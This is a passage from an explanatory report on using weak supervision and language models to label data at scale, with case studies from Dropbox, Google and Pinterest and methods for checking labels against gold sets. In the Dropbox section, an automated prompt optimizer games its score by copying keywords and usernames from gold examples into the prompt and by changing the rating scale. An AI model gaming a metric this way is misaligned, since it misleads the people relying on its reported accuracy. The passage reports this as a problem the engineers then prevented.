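The student usually beat the label model because it found more of the true cases, though it did slightly worse on married couples. Most of the improvement over the baseline came from having more and better sources rather than from estimating the functions' accuracies, since a student trained on a plain average of the votes already reached 0.420 on chemicals causing disease and 0.528 on married couples. According to Ratner and colleagues, the label model helps most when items get a moderate number of votes. If few items get more than one vote, there is little to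 weigh, and if every item gets many votes from decent sources, the majority is nearly always right.

The functions and the student can use different data. In one experiment, the functions read radiologists' written reports, and the student learned to find abnormalities in the X-rays. The student ranked an abnormal X-ray above a normal one 72% of the time, compared with 76% for a student trained on human labels.

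Snorkel's training labels came from labelling functions, but people still had to label some items. Users had a small labelled set for developing their functions and tuning the student, and a separate one for the final test. A later section covers whether it would have been better to use those labels to train a model directly.

### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

The idea behind the label model comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. The documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a modern implementation, describes the method's two alternating steps for crowd workers. The first estimates the probability of each label for every item from the workers' answers and their current error rates. The second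 treats those probabilities as the truth and re-estimates each worker's error rates. A worker who often disagrees with the consensus loses influence, which changes the consensus, and the steps repeat until the estimates settle.

It may still seem odd that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use a shortcut that shows why it can. Suppose three sources vote on every comment, with +1 for abusive and −1 for acceptable. Let Y be the correct label and v₁, v₂ and v₃ the votes. The product v₁Y is +1 when source 1 is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

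a₁ = 2 × (accuracy of source 1) − 1.

Call this the source's score. It is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a coin flip. Since Y² is always 1, v₁v₂ equals (v₁Y)(v₂Y). If the sources' errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[v₁v₂] = a₁a₂.

The left side is the share of comments on which sources 1 and 2 agree, minus the share on which they disagree, so computing it requires no correct labels. Each of the three pairs of sources gives one such equation, and together the three equations are enough to find the three unknown scores.

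Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The moderators know none of this, but they can count that the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of comments. Subtracting the disagreements gives

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and source 1 is 90% accurate. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 yields the other two scores, 0.6 and 0.4.

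The equations have another solution, with scores of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, in which all three sources are usually wrong. The votes can't rule this out, so the method has to assume that the sources are better than chance on average. This simple version also assumes that a source is as accurate on abusive comments as on acceptable ones. Dawid and Skene's model instead estimates separate error rates for each class. With three sources, it has seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of abusive comments), and the eight possible vote patterns give exactly seven independent frequencies.

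The label model uses these accuracies to weight the votes. Suppose source 1 votes "acceptable" and the two weaker sources vote "abusive". If the classes are equally common, the odds of abuse are (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 1.04, so the comment is very slightly more likely to be abusive than acceptable. If only one comment in ten is abusive, the probability of abuse falls to about 10%. A majority vote would call the comment abusive in both cases.

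Fu and colleagues apply the calculation to many sets of three sources and take the mean or median of the results. On standard weak supervision tasks, this approach estimated the label model 170 times faster on average than earlier methods and performed at least as well.

### When sources repeat each other's mistakes

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose sources 1 and 2 are identical, source 3 is independent of them, and all three are 80% accurate. Every true score is 0.6. The identical sources always agree, so the products are now

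E[v₁v₂] = 1, E[v₁v₃] = 0.36, E[v₂v₃] = 0.36.

The same calculation gives a₁² = 1 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 1, so the estimated accuracy is 100% for both copies and 68% for source 3. The label model will always output the copies' label with probability 1, although one label in five is wrong.

The votes alone don't reveal this problem, because two perfect sources and a third, independent source that is right 68% of the time would produce exactly the same rates of agreement. A larger pool would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

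Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Snorkel*. Five labelling functions are identical and no better than coin flips, and five others are independent and 99% accurate. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical functions are 100% accurate and the good ones 50% accurate. The votes could be explained by either group being accurate and the other random, but the wrong explanation fits slightly better because the identical functions always agree, whereas any two good ones agree only 98% of the time.

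A label model can allow for copying if it has enough other sources. Suppose the 80% example had a fourth source, independent of the rest and equally accurate. The estimated accuracy of source 1 would be 80% when calculated from sources 1, 3 and 4, but 100% when calculated from sources 1, 2 and 3, and this contradiction would reveal a problem. Snorkel searches the votes for pairs of functions that agree more than their accuracies would explain. When Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 functions written by workshop participants, many of them probably redundant, a label model that allowed for such pairs reached an F1 of 0.566, compared with 0.500 for the best participant's functions alone. But if every source makes the same mistakes, every set of three produces the same wrong estimate, so the model can't detect the problem from contradictions.

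The moderators can detect the problem with gold labels. On the forum's 500 held-out comments, each of the three sources would be right about 400 times, but the label model predicts 500 for sources 1 and 2 and 340 for source 3. The moderators can also count how often two sources are wrong on the same comment. Two independent sources with 80% accuracy should both be wrong on about 20 of the 500 comments, but sources 1 and 2, which are identical, would both be wrong on about 100.

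### Language models as labelling functions

A language model can serve as a labelling function or write one. *Language Models in the Loop* uses the model as a labelling function, asking it questions that each check for one clue. To find spam, for example, it asks whether a comment tells the reader to do something. "Yes" counts as a vote for spam and any other answer as an abstention. Putting the answers through Snorkel and training a student cut errors by an average of 19.5% compared with asking the model for the label directly. Turning existing code-based functions into prompts also improved the students, by an average of 7.1 percentage points with the best language model. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones are much better at answering the main question directly, so splitting it up may help less now.

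Other systems have the language model write the functions. Snuba, an earlier system described in *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023), generates them without a language model by learning simple models from a small labelled set and using those as functions. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) prompts code-writing models for labelling functions and passes their votes to a standard label model. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) shows a language model sentences with their correct labels and asks for rules of at most ten keywords or text patterns each. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) seeks variety by combining functions based on surface wording, on patterns across the whole collection and on meaning. Once written, a keyword rule takes almost no compute to run on a million comments,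 and a moderator can read it and spot a bad keyword.

Treating several prompts to one language model as separate voters is risky, because the same network answers all of them. If the network does not recognise a new insult, "Is this comment abusive?" and "Does this comment attack someone?" will probably both miss it, and the label model will treat their agreement as evidence that both are accurate. The risk depends on how much the questions differ. *Language Models in the Loop* found only weakly correlated mistakes among prompts about different clues, but rewordings of one question are much closer to the identical sources above.

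Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven companies the same questions about pairs of sentences, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority answer served as gold. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of models' errors and converted the average, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

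n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

With k = 9 models and an error correlation of φ = 0.391, the models are worth n = 2.18 independent votes. Annotators disagreed on many of the items, but even where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The two models with the most similar errors came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models share training data and methods, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

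Kohli then compared ways of combining the votes on three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the sentence-pair task, and AlphaNLI involves choosing the better of two explanations. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 |
| Vote weighted by accuracy on gold labels | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
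| Best single model | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Prediction if errors were independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

Dawid and Skene's method, which works without gold labels, did worse than a plain majority vote on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. Some label models, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), are built for correlated votes, but no weighting can correct a mistake that every model makes. On SNLI, gold labels were most useful for choosing one model and ignoring the other eight. Kohli identified the best model on the same items used to score it, which inflates its score a little, but not enough to explain its 6.5-point lead.

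On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 9% of those unanimous labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Moderators who save time by checking only the comments on which their sources disagree would miss every mistake that the sources share.

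## How do language models extend a few human judgements to a large dataset?

The moderators could describe the forum's rules to one language model and ask it to label all million comments, instead of combining many weak sources. This requires no gold labels, but a short description leaves out much of what the moderators know. Gold labels can supply the missing knowledge as examples in the prompt, as the target of an automatic search for a better prompt, or as training data. The language model can then label comments, or write new ones, to train a smaller model.

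### Examples in the prompt

Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot and a prompt with a few labelled examples few-shot. According to *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), interest in labelling with such prompts grew after a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on several text-labelling tasks at much lower cost.

Zero-shot models have improved a lot since then, but models trained on human labels still often beat them. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 18 social science tasks. They compared them with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on human labels. RoBERTa beat the best of the 19 on 9 of the 17 tasks for which it had a score.

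The largest gap was in judging empathy in messages between peer supporters. RoBERTa had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.72. The best new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.31, slightly below random guessing. A model this capable can probably recognise empathy. It probably scored low because the labellers followed conventions that the prompt didn't explain, which RoBERTa learned from the labels.

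*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) supports this explanation. It replaced the classifiers in 24 published papers with decision models, which choose from a fixed list of labels and give each a probability. A prompt alone was enough on about a quarter of the test sets. Where the prompt fell short, the label's name most often left out a convention that the annotators had followed.

A few gold comments in the prompt can show a model a convention without any training. If the forum allows insults aimed at politicians but not at other users, one example of each makes the rule clearer than the word "abusive" does. With a larger gold set, software can find the gold comments most similar to each new comment and put those in the prompt. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for advertising policy and reports that it can enforce against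 a new pattern of violations within days.

### Searching for a better prompt

People usually improve a prompt by reading the model's mistakes and rewriting the prompt. A prompt optimizer automates this. It runs a prompt on gold items, scores the answers against the human labels, has a language model propose revisions, and keeps the versions that score best. *PrefPO* (2026) describes two common optimizers. MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. GEPA has a language model study records of the prompt's runs and propose specific changes.

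With 500 training labels and a validation set, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* closed most of the gap to the original classifiers by rewording the questions and adjusting the probabilities. This worked about as well as fine-tuning a small text classifier. Fine-tuning an open language model on the same labels closed almost all of the gap.

The search needs gold labels to tell better prompts from worse ones. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested two optimizers without gold labels, and both produced instructions that worked worse than the original codebook, the written guide to the labels.

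### Dropbox Dash

Dropbox has published a detailed account of its labelling system for Dash, a product that searches a company's documents and messages. A ranking model chooses the top results, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The ranking model learns from query-document pairs, each scored for relevance from 1 (not worth showing) to 5 (a close match).

*Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* (Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox gets the scores. A small group of people rates a limited set of pairs from non-sensitive internal data. Engineers use these ratings to tune a language model's prompt and settings until it agrees with people closely enough. The language model then rates hundreds of thousands or millions of pairs, which become training data for the ranking model. The language model would be too slow to rank documents itself during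 a search.

Meyerzon says this multiplies the number of labels by 100. That would imply thousands or tens of thousands of human ratings, though he gives no count. The figure doesn't measure how much the labels improve the ranking model.

Dropbox measures disagreement by squaring the difference between the model's rating and the person's. If the person gave a 5, a model rating of 4 gives an error of 1, while a rating of 1 gives an error of 16. This suits a graded scale better than accuracy, which would treat both mistakes alike.

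Dropbox looks for mistakes by comparing the language model's ratings with what users do. If people keep clicking on a document that the model rated as irrelevant, or skipping one that it rated highly, Dropbox sends the pair to a human reviewer. Clicks are poor labels on their own, since people mostly click what the ranking already shows them, but they come from outside the model and can expose mistakes that it makes with complete confidence. Pairs chosen this way contain unusually many errors, so their error rate would overstate the rate in the whole pool.

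Some mistakes came from missing knowledge, which rewording the general instructions could not supply. At Dropbox, "diet sprite" is the name of an internal performance management tool, and a model without that information could interpret a search for it as one about soft drinks. Human raters look up unfamiliar terms, so Dropbox gave the model tools to do the same before it assigned a rating.

In a later post, *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, Wang and Meyerzon (2026) explain how they moved the labelling to a cheaper model. Their best labeller used OpenAI's o3, which cost too much to run on everything. When they gave its prompt to the open model gpt-oss-120b, quality dropped. They then optimized the prompt with GEPA, which they ran through the DSPy library. Each time the model disagreed with the human rater, GEPA received the size and direction of the error, the rater's explanation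 and the model's reasoning.

The error of gpt-oss-120b fell from 8.83 with the original prompt to 4.86 with the best new one, on a scale from 0 to 100. If 100 is the largest possible squared difference, the typical error fell from about 1.2 rating points to about 0.9. Adapting a prompt to a new model took one or two days instead of one or two weeks, and Dropbox could label 10 to 100 times as much data for the same money. Wang and Meyerzon do not say whether they measured the 4.86 on examples not used in the search, so the error on new examples may be higher.

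In early experiments, the optimizer copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the gold examples into the prompt, which improved the score on those examples but not on others. Some candidate prompts also changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon added instructions forbidding both. They allowed only small changes to the prompt for the o3 labeller, which several other systems relied on. People explained the labeller's mistakes and turned their explanations into one-line rules, such as lowering the rating of most documents more than a year old. The optimizer could only choose which rules to include.

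The error measure also counts answers that software cannot read, which makes a test with gemma-3-12b, a much smaller model, harder to interpret. After a search with MIPROv2, the model's error fell from 46.88 to 17.26, and its malformed answers fell from 358 of 856 to 9. The search clearly fixed the format, but it may not have improved the ratings. If each malformed answer counted as an error of 100, the 358 account for about 42 points of the original error, and the average error on readable answers rose from about 9 to about 16, perhaps because they now included harder pairs.

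Neither post reports how much the new labels improved search results. Dropbox also doesn't show customer data to its human reviewers, so its gold set doesn't measure how well the model rates customers' documents, which have their own internal terms like Dropbox's "diet sprite".

### Google's confusable pairs

Google's advertising team used its experts' labels to train the model. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe a form of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the items that people should label. For a category such as clickbait, the process is as follows:

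1. A language model with a prompt labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. An algorithm groups similar ads within each label and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one.
3. In each overlap, it picks pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. Some of their labels go into fine-tuning the model and the rest into testing it.
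5. The new model labels the ads again, and the cycle repeats until its agreement with the experts stops improving or matches their agreement with each other.

When the model gives different labels to two nearly identical ads, both ads lie close to its decision boundary, where it switches from one label to the other. The model is probably wrong about at least one of them, and the experts' answers show where the boundary should be.

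Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The forum's labeller from the first section agreed with the moderators on 94.4% of comments. They would agree on 80.7% by chance, because both label most comments acceptable. The kappa is therefore 0.71.

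Krause and Chang fine-tuned two small models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers and, separately, on 250 to 450 labels from experts. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts (kappa) on an easier and a harder task.

| Model | Task | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemini Nano-1 | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
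| Gemini Nano-2 (3.25 billion parameters) | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Nano-2 | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Gemini Nano-2 improved substantially with 220 to 400 times fewer labels, though its agreement with the experts stayed well below their agreement with each other (0.81 and 0.78). Gemini Nano-1 performed about as well as before, but with far fewer labels. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no agreement figures.

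The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing confusable pairs, because the expert and crowd sets differed in other ways. The expert labels were more accurate, since the crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 40% of the expert set were violations, compared with 5% of the crowd set. In a fairer test, the same experts would have labelled a random sample with a similar share of violations. The test items also came from the same selection process as the expert training data, which probably favoured the models trained on that data.

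The method can also miss errors that the model makes confidently. If a model confidently labels every comment containing a new insult as acceptable, those comments do not overlap with the abusive ones, so no expert sees them.

Another approach finds kinds of content that the gold set lacks, without using the labeller's answers. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict whether an image belongs to their gold set, then send experts the images with the lowest predicted chance of belonging. They use the resulting set to compare prompts for moderating adult content. Their language models matched a single non-expert but not the experts.

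### Training a small student

A language model can also label a sample of the pool to train a smaller model, which then labels the rest. This is a form of knowledge distillation, and the ranking model in Dash learns this way. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, tested this method on 14 tasks from published social science. For each task, they used 250 human labels to check and adjust a prompt for GPT-4, had it label 1,000 texts, and trained the small language model BERT on those labels. They report median scores on held-out human labels.

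| Labeller | F1 | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on 250 human labels | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 itself | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The student trained on GPT-4's labels nearly matched the F1 score of the one trained on 1,000 human labels, but it made different mistakes. GPT-4 and its student both flagged too many texts, whereas students trained on human labels missed more true cases. Pangakis and Wolken warn that training a student does not remove the teacher's bias.

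Cost was a main reason to use a student. Pangakis and Wolken estimated that labelling 6.2 million tweets on four dimensions with GPT-4 would have cost almost $9,000. At the prices that Ibrahim and Zaki paid in September 2026, labelling a million items would cost about $7,900 with Claude Fable 5.1, $860 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $27 with a decision model called Jev. Training a student just to label a million comments once may no longer be worth the effort.

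*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that screens about 100 billion query-ad pairs a day. It looks for ads that are offensive only in combination with the query, such as an ad for a "night out dress" shown to someone searching for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. Because the system must answer immediately, it uses a small, fast student model. Engineers fine-tuned a Gemini model on human-labelled pairs, used it to label billions more, and trained the student on those machine labels alone.

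In a live experiment, the student let through over 80% fewer offensive pairs than an earlier classifier trained only on human labels. Another, larger Gemini model judged which pairs were offensive. When that model and human specialists had disagreed on difficult examples, a panel of policy experts had sided with the model more often. But the teacher and the judge come from the same model family, so they may share mistakes, and the 80% could be too high. The student also did much better than the earlier classifier on a human-labelled test set, which is stronger evidence that the improvement is real.

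### Writing new examples

A language model can write text to fit a given label. On the forum, it might write 500 abusive comments and 500 acceptable ones, which would help if real abuse were too rare to collect. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) used GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) to write training examples for eight tasks, usually 5,600 per task, and trained BERT on them.

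A model given the same request many times tends to write similar texts. Chung and colleagues made the texts more varied by suppressing words that had already appeared often and by making unlikely words more probable, but the texts then matched their intended labels less often. When they used both methods and corrected every wrong label, the student models' accuracy rose by 14.4 percentage points. Correcting 180 labels was enough for the student models to outperform GPT-3's few-shot labelling. Current models probably follow the requested label more reliably than this 2022 model did.

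Invented comments also differ from the pool. The prompt determines how common each class is, and the insults a language model writes may not resemble those the forum's users write. A student could recognise the invented insults almost perfectly and still miss real ones.

### Errors that follow the content

Whichever route the moderators choose, the errors will rarely be random. Fang and colleagues call an error systematic when it departs from the intended meaning in a consistent and predictable way, for example when a model misclassifies certain topics or does worse on a particular group's writing. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) instead uses "systematic" only for errors due to ambiguity in the task and calls errors due to the model "random", even though a model may repeat them on thousands of similar items.

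In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared the errors in a language model's labels with random errors. They had Llama-3-70b label relationships in text, and about half its labels were wrong. For comparison, they corrupted about half the correct labels at random. Llama's accuracy varied widely between classes, whereas the randomly corrupted labels were about equally accurate in every class. Llama's wrong labels also reflected relationships between classes, and other language models confused classes in similar ways.

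The prompt also affects the errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) had language models, including GPT-OSS, mark names in text. In one collection, the models mostly overlooked names whatever the prompt, but in another, different prompts led to very different kinds of error. So after rewriting a prompt, the moderators cannot assume that the model will make the old mistakes less often, and it may make new ones.

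Larger tests than Kohli's also find that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a newer test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%.

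Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two labellers make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong on a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

of the items. Suppose two models each miss 20% of abusive comments. If their errors were independent, both would miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for one way of reading answers from pairs of open models in the same family, both would miss 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, both would miss 8.2%. Choosing a second model from another company therefore helps a little, but choosing a more accurate one can help more.

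### Label collapse in Bengali comments

Label collapse is an extreme form of systematic error in which a labeller puts nearly everything into a few classes. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had unspecified versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. They compared the models with people on a gold set of 500 comments. The table shows how many comments each labeller put in four of the classes.

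| Label | Humans | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| "Other" topic | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |

On average, the models missed 80% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. Claude collapsed far less than the others but, unlike them, it overcounted negative sentiment, labelling 231 comments negative where people labelled 90. Its total for sarcasm is close to the human one, but it may have chosen different comments.

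The high agreement between the models made the problem hard to see. All four agreed that about 96% of the comments they had all labelled were not sarcastic, but two labellers that each flagged a random 2% of comments would also agree on 96% of comments. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was −0.001, so the models agreed on sarcasm no more than they would by chance.

Pramanik and colleagues blame the instruction to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when unsure. This is plausible, but they did not test a prompt without it, and the human annotators, who had the same instruction, did not overuse those labels to the same degree. The models' prompt also included instructions to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate and to return a whole labelled file at once, which could have encouraged shortcuts.

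Pramanik and colleagues also found this collapse in a student model. They tested BanglaBERT, a Bengali language model trained on Claude's labels, on the gold set. For hate speech, its accuracy was 93% but its macro-F1 was only 0.48, about what it would have scored by answering "No" to every comment.

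## What can a held-out gold set show about machine labels?

The four models that labelled the Bengali comments mostly agreed with one another, and only a comparison with the 500 human labels showed how much the models had missed. This check works best when the held-out gold set is a random sample of the pool. Suppose the forum's moderators draw 200 comments at random from the million, label them, and find that the labeller got 180 right.

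The measured accuracy is 90%, but a different 200 comments would have given a slightly different figure. One standard way to express this uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is to keep every true accuracy p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96·√[p(1 − p)/n],

where p̂ is the measured accuracy and n is the number of gold comments. The square root is the typical size of the sampling error, and the factor 1.96 makes the interval contain the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from 85% to 93%, so the pool could contain anywhere from 66,000 to 149,000 wrong labels.

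Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many gold comments. With 800 comments and the same 90% score, the interval would run from 88% to 92%. The size of the pool hardly matters, so a random sample of 200 comments is about as precise for a pool of a million as for a pool of 100,000.

### Rare classes

If 5% of the comments are abusive, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten abusive ones. If the labeller catches eight of those ten, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%, so it could be missing about half of all abusive comments or as few as 6%. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points would take about 250 abusive comments, which means labelling about 5,000 random ones.

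Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested how well language models sort patients' messages into four levels of urgency, from self-care to emergency. Their 300 gold messages included only 26 emergencies. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model overall, recognised 17 of them (65%), but with so few emergencies the interval was wide, from 46% to 85%.

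None of the four leading models rated an emergency two or more levels too low, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0% for that error. Zhou and Li calculated their intervals by resampling the gold messages, and resampling cannot produce an error that the original sample lacks. The formula above gives an upper limit of 13%.

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which divides the pool into groups and samples more heavily from those where the rare class is concentrated. The moderators could use the labeller's scores to separate the most suspicious 100,000 comments from the other 900,000, and label 300 random comments from each group. Suppose they find 147 abusive comments in the suspicious group and none in the other, and the labeller flagged 120 of the 147. Each labelled comment from the suspicious group represents about 333 comments in the pool. The estimate is therefore 49,000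 abusive comments, of which the labeller caught 40,000, a sensitivity of 82%.

The weights matter because each comment from the larger group represents 3,000 others. If the moderators had found one abusive comment there that the labeller missed, the estimate would have dropped to 77%. So they need to check enough comments from the group that looks safe. If that group contains about 1,000 abusive comments, this design measures sensitivity to within about 8 points, compared with 14 for a simple random sample of 600.

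### Using the same gold twice

Trying several prompts is worthwhile. On some tasks, Baumann and colleagues found that the best prompt beat the average one by five points or more. But the winner's curse inflates the best prompt's score on the gold comments used to choose it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. When someone picks the best of K prompts on fresh gold items, its score overstates its true accuracy by an average of

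(1 − h²)·σ·κ_K.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the prompts' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For four prompts, κ_K is 1.03.

Suppose the true accuracies of four prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and measuring them on a small gold set adds noise of 6 points. The standard deviation of the measured accuracies, σ, is then √(2² + 6²), or 6.3 points, and the share of their variance that comes from true differences, h², is 4/40, or 0.1. The top-scoring prompt will typically score 6.5 points above the average prompt, but only about 0.65 points of that lead are real. With 16 times as many gold items, the noise falls to 1.5 points and the lead shrinks to 2.6 points, of which 1.6 are real.

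Automatic prompt optimizers usually reuse the same items in every round. Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 unused items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, the optimizer that Dropbox used. On bank customers' questions, GEPA's score on 16 validation items rose by 18.8 points while its real accuracy rose by 1.2.

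The simplest remedy is to set aside some gold items for the final measurement. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, although a single estimate of the improvement was still typically off by about 6 points. Cross-validation, which rotates the data used for training and testing, is less useful here than for models that are retrained each time. Fang and colleagues point out that a fixed prompt normally gives the same answers however the gold set is divided.

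A separate set can also show that a prompt suits only one model. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) used DeepSeek to tune a prompt on 540 human-labelled examples, then tested it on 108 others. DeepSeek's kappa with the human labels fell from 0.555 to 0.350. With the same prompt, Kimi, another model, scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second, perhaps because the tuning had targeted DeepSeek's mistakes.

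### Limiting what each check reveals

If gold labels are too scarce for a new set each time, the moderators can reuse one set but limit how often they test against it and how much they learn from each test. Suppose they will use a labeller only if the 500 held-out comments show that it is more than 85% accurate. They allow themselves four attempts, learn only whether each one passed, and stop at the first pass. The only result they can act on is a failure, which doesn't help them find a prompt that happens to suit those comments. They can keep the total risk of a false pass below 5% by allowing a 1.25% risk on each attempt, which raises the required score only from about 87.6% to 88.6%. The guarantee no longer holds if they read the individual mistakes and rewrite the prompt to fix them.

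Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a more general version of this argument and show how misleading unrestricted reuse of a holdout set can be. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, all with random labels. The analyst picked 500 of 10,000 attributes that correlated by chance with the labels in both sets, and combined them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the held-out examples was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

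Their solution is the reusable holdout, in which software stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the software scores it on both the training and the held-out data.
2. If the two scores are close, the software returns the training score.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
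4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst usually learns only that the two scores are close, so the held-out data can support many questions. The method prevented the overfitting in Dwork and colleagues' simulation, but they used looser settings that don't carry its formal guarantee. That guarantee requires far more data than most gold sets contain. By the paper's theorem, answering 100 questions to within five points with 95% confidence would take over five million gold comments, even with the smallest possible budget. For a few hundred gold comments, a handful of pass-or-fail checks is more practical.

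### Easy items

A large, unused gold set can still mislead if someone chose its items because they were easy. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label all their messages, and two researchers then reviewed and corrected some of the labels.

| Gold messages | Number | Machine labels kept | Kappa with final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases for use in prompts | 40 | 85% | 0.86 |
| Evaluation set | 300 | 62% | 0.35 |

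Claude had labelled the 40 messages with high confidence, and the researchers considered them clear. Zhou and Li chose them as examples for prompts, where clear cases are useful, and did not present the agreement on them as a measure of overall accuracy. Used that way, it would make the labels seem nearly as good as human ones, but the researchers changed more than a third of the labels in the larger set.

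Zhou and Li chose the 300 messages by using keywords to find more urgent cases and ranking the messages within each keyword group by priority. The sample was therefore not random, and results from a sample chosen this way can't easily be weighted to represent all 110,000 messages. The final labels may also be too close to Claude's, since reviewers who start from a suggested label may tend to keep it. The reviewers were not clinicians.

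### When the gold labels are disputed

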